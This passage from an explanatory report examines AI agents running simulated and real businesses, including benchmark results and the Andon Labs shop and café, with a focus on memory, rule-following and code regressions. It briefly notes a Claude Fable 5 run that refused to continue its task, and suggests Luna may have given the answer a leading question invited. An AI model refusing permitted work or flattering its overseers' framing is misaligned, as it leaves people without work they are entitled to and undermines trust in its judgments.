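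The program had other advantages over the agents too. It buys advertising on the most effective channel for its chosen group, using the simulator's table of results. The agents can't see that table, and an agent choosing at random would pick the best channel only 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed the agents faced, and reported the best one. An agent with the same advantage would have had 24 practice runs through the same 500 days.

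The comparison is evidence that the agents missed a profitable strategy that was available with their tools. It is not a fair contest between a simple program and an agent, because the program started with its designers' knowledge. To measure how much of the gap comes from that knowledge, researchers could make the program find the best advertising channel by trial. They could also choose its settings on some seeds and test it on new ones.

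The ranking has also changed between versions of the test. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* describes earlier results in which three models beat the same $15.76 million baseline:

| Model | Earlier best run | Best run in the July revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
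| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |

In one of the three earlier Fable 5 runs, the model refused to continue, and in the other two, Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests. But these problems can't explain why the other two models did so much worse in July. The baseline program's result stayed the same, which suggests that the basic rules of the market did too. However, a change to tools that the program doesn't use wouldn't affect its score. The cause remains unclear, so the claim that a fixed program beats every agent deserves less confidence than the more general finding that most agents lose money and that their results vary enormously.

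*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a test from Alibaba, deals with part of the fairness problem by comparing agents with programs that could use only the information available to the agents. In the test, 15 models ran a simulated shop that buys from suppliers and sells across borders. The best program still earned more than twice the $188,488 that the best model averaged, and 51% of the agents' runs lost money.

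That program adapts much more than the one in *CEO-BENCH*. It keeps an estimate of demand, updates it after each round of sales, and uses it to set prices, advertising and stock. Its success shows that adapting can work without a language model, at least when someone has worked out in advance which quantities to track. But its designers also understood how the market worked, and hiding the market's data from the program doesn't remove that advantage.

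*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Agents managed a football club for 20 simulated years, trading players, negotiating contracts and answering to a board that could fire them. All 15 models lasted the full term in every run, while programs without access to hidden information collapsed in seven of nine runs. Those programs seem to have included one that acted at random and one that did nothing, so their collapses aren't strong evidence against well-designed programs. A program that could read the players' hidden abilities scored 95.5, compared with 90.9 for Fable 5, the best model.

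An owner can't assume that either a program or an agent will do better in a given market. Where a good rule is already known, a program is probably the safer choice for routine work. Writing such a rule is much harder for a market nobody has studied.

### Late feedback and outdated rules

In the *MerchantBench* simulation, the agent can see a supplier's price change or shortage promptly, but refunds, bad reviews and penalties appear only after customers have received their orders. To learn from a refund, the agent has to connect it to the product and supplier it chose some time ago, then check whether other orders have the same problem.

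Across 48 runs of a simulated year, the best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Agents gradually stopped acting, monitored fewer parts of the business or failed to respond to late feedback. They sometimes wrote a wrong assumption in their notes and became more committed to it each time they read it.

People don't always outperform agents at this kind of work. When six people tried *FM-Bench* for the first time, four of their clubs collapsed, and the best of the six did only as well as the weakest models.

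Wang and colleagues also found that quick feedback doesn't guarantee learning. An agent that bids for a player soon finds out whether the selling club accepts, but the club's lowest acceptable price is hidden, and each rejected bid raises it. The models typically needed about 30 offers for each player they signed. Even after hundreds of rejections, none had learned what prices the clubs would accept.

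Sometimes the rules change. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks based on procedures at a large payments company. The agent deals with a simulated customer and has access to 789 documents and 601 business tools. Some documents are out of date, and some apply only to certain products or regions.

When rules change, an agent has to work out which rule was in force when an event happened and whether it applies to the customer in question. Following the newest document isn't enough. For example, an insurance policy that expired last month may still cover an accident from the month before.

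Some of the tasks also require a decision before all the information is available. In one, the agent needs to book a priority delivery, but the booking period ends before the warehouse confirms that the goods are ready. An agent that waits for confirmation will miss the deadline. In general, suppose an unnecessary booking costs $b$, missing a necessary one costs $m$, and the goods will be ready with probability $p$. Booking early is worthwhile on average if $pm > (1-p)b$, or

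$$p > \frac{b}{b+m}.$$

With a $50 booking fee and a $450 penalty for late delivery, the agent should book if the goods have more than a 10% chance of being ready. Waiting to be certain would be a mistake, even though it looks careful.

An agent passes a task only if it reaches the goal, follows the rules throughout and avoids prohibited side effects. For example, if an account holds $60 and must always keep at least $20, an agent that pays out all $60 fails, even if a refund later restores the balance. In four runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent reached its goal and ended with enough money in reserve, but had broken the reserve rule earlier. Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal in 42.0% of runs but passed in 32.7%, so more than a fifth of the runs that reached the goal broke a rule or caused prohibited side effects.

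*BizAgentBench* includes newer models than *CEO-BENCH*, but they still have trouble. Claude Opus 5 passed 64.0% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. Its tasks end, however, so they can't show whether the agents would learn from a mistake that surfaced three months later.

GPT-6 Sol completed 40.0% of the tasks in all three of its attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, that figure would be about 23%. Like GPT-5 in METR's tests, it is reliable on some tasks and weak on others, which is easier for an owner to manage than failures that could happen on any task. But a rule change can turn a task the agent handles well into one it handles badly, and its past record won't show that this has happened.

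## Remembering rules, promises and outcomes

An agent can learn only from experience it remembers. Suppose the lamp shop's agent finds out in month two that a wholesaler sends broken lamps. It needs to recall this in month six, when the same wholesaler offers a discount, but by then the complaints have left its context window.

### Keeping text that no longer fits

Harness designers have four main ways to deal with text that the window can't hold:

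| Method | What the agent still has | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | The most recent text, word for word | Everything older |
| Summary | A short account of the older text, written by the model | Any detail the model left out |
| Note file | Whatever the agent chose to write down | Whatever didn't seem worth writing down |
| Search over past records | Every stored email, order and conversation | Nothing, but it sees a record only if it searches for it |

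Many harnesses combine them, as *E-Commerce Bench* and *CEO-BENCH* do with trimming and notes.

Summaries lose information gradually. The model usually writes each new summary from the previous one plus the latest text, so a detail has to survive every rewriting. If a promise to a customer has a 90% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of surviving ten and about a 4% chance of surviving 30. A model instructed to carry every promise forward should do much better, but it's hard to know in advance which other details will matter. For example, a summary might leave out a customer's remark that she is moving house because it seems trivial, and the shop might then send a lamp to her old address.

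A note file doesn't fade in this way, because the text stays the same until someone edits it. The main design choice is whether the harness or the agent opens the file. The harness can put all the notes in the context window at every call, which ensures the agent sees them but requires them to be short. If the agent opens the file itself, the notes can run to hundreds of pages, but the agent needs a reason to look.

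Search has the same weakness, and it also returns old records alongside new ones. An agent that searches for the wholesaler's price list may find three versions, two of them out of date.

### Writing, keeping, retrieving and applying

In month four, the lamp shop promised a customer a refund, and in month six the customer's parcel arrives. For the customer to get the money, the agent has to complete four steps:

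1. **Writing down.** The agent records the promise when it makes it. This is easy to skip, because the promise is still in the window and doesn't yet seem to need recording.
2. **Keeping.** The record survives for two months. An agent with room for only 20 notes may delete it to make space for something else.
3. **Retrieving.** The agent finds the record when the parcel arrives.
4. **Applying.** The agent pays the right amount, once. It might instead read the note and then follow the shop's standard returns policy, which allows no refund after 30 days.

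Memory tests often ask about the past, for example "What did we promise this customer in month four?" The question includes the name, the date and the fact that there was a promise, so the agent knows what to search for. When the agent handles a parcel, it sees only a name on the label, and it has to suspect that there is something to find before it will look. An agent could therefore answer every question about its promises correctly and still break every promise that nobody asked about. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right moment *prospective memory* and distinguish it from recalling past events.

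The agent could search its records before every action, but if it made 40 decisions a day and checked ten kinds of rule for each, it would run 400 searches a day, and most would find nothing useful. It would need fewer searches if each were attached to an event, such as looking up the customer's name whenever a parcel arrives. Like an alarm, this works only for events that someone has foreseen.

### Andon Market from April to September

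Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the agent Luna runs on a $100,000 budget, shows how much an agent can do before a business opens. Observer reports that the rent is $7,500 a month and that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch, found contractors on Yelp and recruited staff through LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. Luna offered some applicants work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes.

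Luna also made some odd mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor, and it tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan. The shop still opened in April with staff and goods on the shelves.

The day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. SFist (2026), describing what seems to be the same lapse, says instead that Luna forgot to schedule staff. Keeping the rota in a fixed place would help only if Luna had made one.

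In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorized the human employee to take payment. The pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the agent. Payment links failed, some of its instructions contradicted others, and some messages got no reply. The mugs arrived broken. The contradictory instructions may have been a memory failure, since an agent that doesn't reread a conversation can easily contradict it, but the outage and the broken mugs weren't memory failures.

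A smaller mistake is better evidence because Luna kept repeating it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report in which Luna mistakes a built-in electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. A human manager would probably need correcting once. Luna either didn't write the correction down or didn't retrieve it when the next photo arrived. It also drew the shop's logo, a moon with a face, slightly differently each time. Reusing one saved image file would have prevented that.

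Carson calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. But he also says it's almost as if he runs the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. If so, the shop relies partly on Carson's memory.

The shop hasn't made a profit. Soon after it opened, Luna told KTVU that it predicted a profit within three months. In May, Luna put monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. By September the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to SFGate.

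Forgetting probably explains little of this loss. The rent alone is about equal to the shop's revenue, and SFGate's reporter found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, and Backlund told Observer that Luna was good at setting prices and handling logistics. Judging Luna's memory requires a case where it knew a rule and had clear occasions to use it.

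### An attendance policy that Luna forgot

Luna wrote the shop's employee handbook itself. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator*. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Since the worker was on time only six times, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three were unexcused and fell within 30 days, the policy called for a formal warning at least 14 shifts before the end of that record. The shop also lost business because of the lateness. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an August 14 Andon Labs post saying the store stayed closed for hours. The worker also bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Another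 time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because going out would leave the store unattended.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and, after a further reminder, recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The four steps went as follows:

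| Step | The rule | The worker's record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down | Luna wrote the policy | Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals |
| Keeping | The handbook stayed in Luna's stored records | Earlier warnings were also on record |
| Retrieving | Luna found the handbook when people told it to search | Luna took the warnings into account when people mentioned them |
| Applying | Luna proposed a warning | Luna then recommended dismissal |

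The figure of six comes from TechFeed, which relays a report by The Decoder. Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna could still find it by searching, so the text must still have existed and the failure was in retrieving it. A backup copy would not have helped, but a program that displayed the policy at every late arrival might have.

According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and an Andon Labs employee then told it that the worker had already received warnings. The handbook prescribes a formal warning for a worker with no previous warnings, so on this account Luna applied the rule correctly to an incomplete record rather than being too lenient. In TechFeed's less favorable version, Luna proposed only a verbal warning, which is milder than its own policy. After the reminder, Luna reviewed the worker's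 whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

The accounts also differ on what Luna had done before. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes several months of escalating warnings and extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs post in which Luna and its counterpart at the Stockholm café gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. The earlier post may cover only the first months. If Luna did issue warnings, it later forgot those too.

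#### Forgetting or leniency

A manager can remember a rule and still choose not to enforce it. Some evidence suggests Luna was lenient as well as forgetful, since it and the café's agent approved all 26 leave requests they received. Andon Labs also replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in only 20% of runs. Recommendations on the same case evidently vary by model, so better memory wouldn't have made all the models act alike.

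The evidence for forgetting is that Luna's recommendation changed as people gave it more of the facts. But people also asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", which suggests an answer, and a model that tends to agree with people may give that answer. To separate the two explanations, Andon Labs could have shown Luna the handbook and the attendance log without asking anything about the worker.

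The search for a replacement shows an agent setting a condition and then failing to apply it. The candidate Luna favored had missed the first interview it scheduled, Barmann reports. According to TechFeed, the models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's behavior, they advised checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, yet it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. If these were the same 21 replays, the models asked for references and then recommended hiring without any in at least 14. The candidate wasn't hired, but only because Andon Labs required one successful reference check.

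Andon Labs is the source for nearly all of this, and it chose which events to publish. It also has an interest in the results, since it opened its platform for autonomous businesses to outside users as a research preview in September. It's unclear which model forgot the handbook, because The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' founders had told Observer they would try new models as they came out, so Luna may have changed models between April and August.

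### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. AP reports that the café's agent, Mona, uses Google's Gemini and had instructions to run the business profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Before the opening, Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, advertised for baristas and set up accounts with wholesalers. Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* adds that Mona designed the menu and interviewed applicants by phone.

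Mona also obtained permits for handling food and, eventually, for outdoor seating. Its first application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison quotes. Like a failing test in programming, the police response showed the agent that its work wasn't good enough yet.

Nobody does this for the bread order. Some days Mona misses the bakeries' daily deadline, and the baristas have to take sandwiches off the menu. Other days it orders far too much bread. It has also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. When it notices a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

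Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the likely cause of the ordering problems is Mona's "limited context window". Once an old order leaves the window, she said, Mona completely forgets placing it. This would explain repeat orders. If an agent can see only the last week and buys two weeks' supply of napkins whenever it sees no order, it will order every week and buy twice what the café uses, even though each order looks reasonable by itself.

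But a short context window can't be the whole explanation. Mona bought canned tomatoes, which none of the café's dishes uses, and it couldn't have learned that from even a perfect record of past orders. An agent with a daily deadline needs a reminder at the right hour more than a record of last week. Mona could probably also have looked up its past orders, since wholesalers normally confirm them by email. If so, it failed to retrieve information that it still had.

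Showing Mona the current stock and all open orders before each purchase could test Petersson's explanation. If Mona stopped repeating orders but kept buying canned tomatoes, forgetting would explain only the repeat orders. Anthropic gave its office shopkeeper a similar inventory system in the second phase of Project Vend, but it also changed the model, so the effect of the inventory system can't be separated from that of the new model.

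The baristas display Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak says that ordering isn't Mona's best side, but that Mona is a surprisingly good boss and the café is a nicer place to work than others he has known.

Business is slow at the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona. The café took in about $1,068 in its first week. By the time of AP's report, it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as or more than the café earned.

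Those fees make memory a business decision. Each call generally incurs a charge for every token in the window, so a longer window for Mona would raise a bill that the café already can't cover. A stock list would be far cheaper, because it would replace weeks of old emails with a few lines.

### Notes and final funds in YC-Bench

The policy was useful only if Luna opened its handbook. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a simulation from the company Collinear AI, removes that step. It puts agents in charge of a start-up for a simulated year, with $200,000, eight employees and a market of jobs to choose from. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of history, but it inserts the full contents of the agent's notepad into the instructions at every turn, so the agent never has to remember to check it.

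About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts a job from one, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the advertised payment. These clients pay well and nothing identifies them in advance, so the agent has to connect its failures to the client's name and remember the name after the failures have left its context window.

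He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. The table lists them by average final funds, highest first:

| Model | Notes written per 100 turns | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.6 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.9 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 2 of 3 |
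| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 |

The top three models each averaged more than $1 million, with Opus 4.6 at $1.27 million. Only two others averaged more than $200,000. He et al. call notepad use the strongest predictor of success.

As a rough check, the correlation between the models' rankings by notes and by funds in the table is about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Without the top three models, it falls to about 0.33, which is weak for nine models. The link therefore depends mostly on three strong models that write a lot of notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but lost nearly half its starting money on average.

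#### Why the correlation doesn't settle the matter

A capable model might write good notes and also earn more for other reasons, such as choosing the right employees for each job. In that case, taking away its notepad might barely reduce its earnings. Success also gives an agent more to write about. Opus 4.6, for example, used its notes partly to track how often it succeeded with each client.

GPT-5.4 Mini may have written few notes just because it did little of anything. It wrote a note only once in about 500 turns, but it issued only about four commands of any kind per 100 turns. Notes made up about 5% of its commands, compared with 4% for Opus 4.6.

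The content of the agents' notes is somewhat better evidence that notes helped than how often the agents wrote them. Opus 4.6 typically identified the trap clients by about turn 25 and wrote itself a rule to avoid them. The top three models accepted trap jobs about a quarter as often as the next best model. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes didn't list any clients to avoid. It is plausible that the notes helped, because avoiding trap clients directly affects how much money an agent makes.

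Even so, an agent with no notes could get the same information by running a command called "client history" before accepting a job. The command shows how many jobs for each client have succeeded and failed, and the instructions recommend checking it. To find out how much the notepad matters, researchers would have to run the same model with and without it. They could also give Sonnet 4.6 the notes that Opus 4.6 wrote and see whether its results improve.

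In a related experiment, He and colleagues varied how many turns of history four of the models could see. Three models earned the most with 30 turns, GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and each model did worse with histories longer than its best length. Longer histories were therefore not a simple substitute for good notes, though the exact best length is uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

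#### Notes that the agent ignored or didn't update

The harness in *YC-Bench* displays the notepad at every turn, so the benchmark shows how often agents fail to apply a rule they can see. On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 correctly worked out how to check whether a job could meet its deadline, and wrote a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any. Grok 4.20 noted that it had one month of money left, and later, with six days of money left, took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted a job from a client on its list of clients to avoid.

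He and colleagues see a gap between reasoning and execution in Sonnet 4.6's behavior. But the benchmark's instructions also tell the agent to run several jobs at once when possible, which conflicts with the rule Sonnet wrote for itself, so it may have been following the instructions instead of its notes. That wouldn't explain why it skipped the deadline check, and 41% of its failed jobs would have succeeded if it had assigned all eight employees to them.

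Sonnet 4.6 also left an outdated balance in its notes. It stopped updating them early, and they still listed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. The harness reported the true balance at the start of every turn, and there's no sign that the agent relied on the wrong figure. An agent that had to ask for its balance, as in *E-Commerce Bench*, could have trusted its notes and kept spending money it didn't have.

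Adding a date would make such a note much safer, because "$152,000 on March 3" is still true in June. If a figure changes daily, it's better to note where to find it than to copy it.

An outdated rule is harder to spot than an outdated balance. In *YC-Bench* a trap client never changes, so an agent loses nothing by avoiding it forever. A real wholesaler that sent broken lamps in month two may have changed its packaging by month six, and an agent that never reviews its list of suppliers to avoid will keep paying more elsewhere. *BizAgentBench* comes closer to this problem because it mixes expired documents with current ones, but the company wrote those documents and the agent only has to choose among them. An agent running its own shop also has to notice when one of its own rules no longer applies.

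## Repairing and changing a system already in use

An agent that notices the lamp shop's broken payment link and remembers every promise the shop has made can still break the returns page while fixing the link. Researchers can measure this risk best in software, because they can score a new program and a later change to it with the same kind of test.

### Why programs in use keep changing

In 1974 the computer scientists Meir Lehman and László Belady began to formulate what became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution. The laws apply to programs that depend on changing conditions, such as a shop's checkout, which has to work with current tax rates, phones, payment companies and customers' habits. They don't apply to a program that solves a fixed mathematical puzzle, which is finished once it gives the right answer. According to the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting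 a program like the checkout or it becomes less and less satisfactory. According to the law of increasing complexity, it grows more complex as people change it, unless somebody works to keep it simple.

Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, software quality declines during maintenance unless extra work is done to prevent it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents maintain code, omits this condition when it cites Lehman's laws and states that quality inherently degrades. Because the decline can be prevented, an agent should also keep a program easy to change each time it changes it, although the owner will usually ask only for the change.

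Maintenance is much of the cost of software. Around 1980, Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed several hundred data-processing departments and found that maintenance took roughly half of programmers' time. Only about a fifth of that work was fixing faults, and most of the rest was improving programs for their users or adapting them to new data and equipment. Chen, Xu and colleagues cite a later, higher estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost.

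These shares depend heavily on how long a program stays in use. If yearly maintenance costs 15% as much as the build, it makes up 13% of the total cost after one year, 60% after ten and 75% after 20. The high estimates therefore describe programs that stayed in use for many years. An agent that builds a prototype people will abandon within a month has done nearly all the work the prototype will need.

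### A quick fix and the next three changes

A *regression* is a function that worked before a change and fails after it. *Technical debt* is the programmer Ward Cunningham's metaphor for the extra work that a shortcut causes later, like interest on a loan.

Suppose the lamp shop's website works out the delivery charge in three places: the basket, the payment page and the confirmation email. The owner asks for free delivery on orders of $50 or more. The agent can add the rule separately in each place, or it can write one shared rule and connect all three places to it. Both versions pass today's tests, and the separate copies take one edit fewer. Then the owner asks for three more changes:

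| Change | Edits with three copies | Edits with one shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free delivery from $50 | 3 | 4 |
| Raise the limit to $60 | 3 | 1 |
| Always charge for floor lamps | 3 | 1 |
| Free delivery within the city | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent gets each edit right 95% of the time, independently. Making all three later changes takes nine edits with separate copies, and the agent has a 63% chance of getting them all right. With the shared rule, the same changes take three edits, which raises the chance to 86%.

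Suppose the agent raises the free-delivery limit to $60 in the basket but misses the payment page. A customer with a $55 order now sees a delivery charge in the basket that disappears at payment. The two pages used to show the same charge, so this is a regression. But a test that checks only the basket will pass, and the agent may not find out until someone compares the shop's revenue with its delivery bills.

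The shortcut would be the better choice if the rule never changed again, because it saves one edit today. But each later change requires two extra edits, and an agent judged only on today's tests has no reason to consider how often the rule will change.

### Agents that change the same code repeatedly

Three tests from March 2026 require agents to build on their own earlier changes. *SWE-CI* and *SWE-Milestone* start from old versions of public software projects and have agents make changes that the projects' developers later made. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives agents the same tasks separately, so it offers the clearest comparison between one-off and continuing work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program from scratch and then extend it.

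| | *SWE-Milestone* | *SWE-CI* | *SlopCodeBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 projects, with 9 to 23 milestones each | 100 tasks, with up to 20 rounds each | 36 programs, with 3 to 8 rounds each |
| What counts against the agent as a regression | A test that passed at the start of a milestone now fails | A test that passed before a change now fails | A test from an earlier round fails, even if it has never passed |
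| Comparison | The same milestones, each on the developers' own code | The developers' changes to the same projects | 473 public projects |

#### SWE-Milestone

A milestone is a group of related changes, such as adding a feature, and the agent gets a written specification for it. On average, about 17 failing tests must start to pass, and 6,218 existing tests must keep passing. If the agent fixes $F$ of the $N$ required tests and breaks $B$ others, its *recall* $R$ and *precision* $P$ are

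$$R = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad P = \frac{F+1}{F+B+1}.$$

The milestone score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an agent fixes 16 of 17 required tests and breaks 30 existing ones. Its recall is 94%, but its precision is 36%, so it scores 52%. It would have scored 97% if it had broken none, and the 30 broken tests are less than half a percent of those that had to keep passing.

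Leading models scored above 80% when they did each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code. When they built on their own earlier work, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores fell most on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones in continuous work, and most of the completed milestones were early ones.

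Since the milestones were the same in both conditions, their difficulty can't explain the gap. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new functions at a nearly steady rate as a project went on, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents could fix them. One early mistake could make tests fail at many later milestones. In an analysis of Opus 4.6's errors, the most common root cause was faulty logic in the right place, rather than a missing part or an unnecessary change.

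The gap's size is less certain than its existence. The scoring heavily penalizes regressions, including some broken tests that an owner might care little about. The models may also have seen these projects during training. Memorized code would probably help most in the separate tasks, where the surrounding code still matches the original, so memorization could have widened the gap.

#### SWE-CI

In *SWE-CI*, the starting and target versions of a project are an average of 233 days of real development apart. Each round begins with a test run. An "architect" agent then studies the failures and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. SWE-CI has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

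Most of the 20 models caused a regression in more than three quarters of their tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half. The standard is demanding because one broken test in any round is enough to fail. A model that avoids regressions in 93% of rounds would have only a 23% chance of getting through 20 rounds without one. The researchers also banned both agents from running tests themselves. Running the existing tests before handing over a change would catch many of these regressions, so agents in ordinary use may do better.

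To reward changes that hold up, Chen, Xu and colleagues give later rounds more weight. If $a_i$ is the share of the gap between the starting and target versions that the agent has closed by round $i$ (or a negative number if fewer tests pass than at the start), the score over $n$ rounds is

$$E = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^n a_n}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^n}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is at least 1, unlike the discount factor for a continuing task, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. At $\gamma = 1.1$, the last of 20 rounds counts about six times as much as the first. As $\gamma$ rises, models from OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek fall in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rise. An owner who plans to keep a program for years might therefore choose a different model than an owner who needs a result this week.

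It's less clear that agents get worse at avoiding regressions in later rounds. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. The increase could also reflect harder work, because agents deal with the easy requirements first and leave the harder ones for later rounds.

#### SlopCodeBench

In *SlopCodeBench*, the agent gets a new specification each round and starts a fresh session with only the code it wrote before. It never sees the tests. In one task, the agent builds a program that searches source code for patterns. The program must search Python files in the first round, two more languages from the second, and another three from the fifth. An agent that writes its first version around Python alone will have to rework much of it later.

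No agent passed every round of any program. The best, running on GPT-5.5, passed all the new tests in 28.1% of rounds, but passed both the new and old tests in only 14.8%. So in nearly half of the rounds where it passed all the new tests, it failed at least one test from an earlier round. Some of those failures were probably caused by faults the agent had never fixed, rather than by regressions.

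Across the 15 models, the pass rate on the most basic requirements fell from 64.6% in the first round to 35.5% in the last, and the average cost of a round more than doubled. But no agent was given a well-written program to continue from at round five, so the pass rate may have fallen just because the last round was harder. The drop is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of earlier work than the gap in *SWE-Milestone*.

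The three tests used models that are now at least several months old. In *SWE-CI*, every newer model scored higher than its predecessors from the same company, so current models would probably do better on all three.

### Untidy code as a cause of failure

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how untidy the agents' code became. One of their measures, *erosion*, starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through it. Each "if" in the code generally adds one. They give each function a mass of

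$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

and define erosion as the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10.

The delivery rule's problem appeared on a larger scale in one program, where Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same main function for eight rounds. The function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, so its mass increased about 18-fold. Seven settings each had two nearly identical blocks of code, where one shared function would have been enough.

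The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 public Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the public projects. However, a small program written in a few hours is very different from a mature library. Each round in *SlopCodeBench* also adds a whole feature, while a change to a public project may only correct a spelling mistake, so it is hard to compare how fast they deteriorate.

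*SWE-CI* offers a closer comparison, because the agents and the human developers worked on the same projects. On tasks the models solved, most models followed formatting conventions better than the developers, but all 20 did worse on an index of maintainability that takes complexity into account. They also changed fewer lines, which suggests that they made the smallest change that would pass and left the program's structure alone.

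*SlopCodeBench* gives little support for the idea that untidy code causes the later failures. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate in the next round was only −0.02. The program's length was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid untidy code cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds it passed in full also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

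The harm from technical debt may take more than eight rounds to appear, or erosion may be a poor measure of that debt. Erosion had a weak positive correlation (0.17) with the cost of the next round, as one would expect if untidy code takes longer to change. For now, the evidence that agents break working functions is much stronger than the evidence that untidy code causes them to do so.

### Repair while customers are waiting

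An agent adding a feature can take another hour without doing much harm, but when a live service fails, the losses continue until a repair works. Suppose an alarm goes off because 30% of the lamp shop's payments are failing. The agent may have caused this with a change it made last night, the payment company may have a fault, or a rush of visitors may have overloaded the server. The agent can check when the failures began, whether other shops have the same problem and how quickly pages load. After a repair, it needs to test a payment, since the alarm might have stopped only because customers gave up trying to pay.

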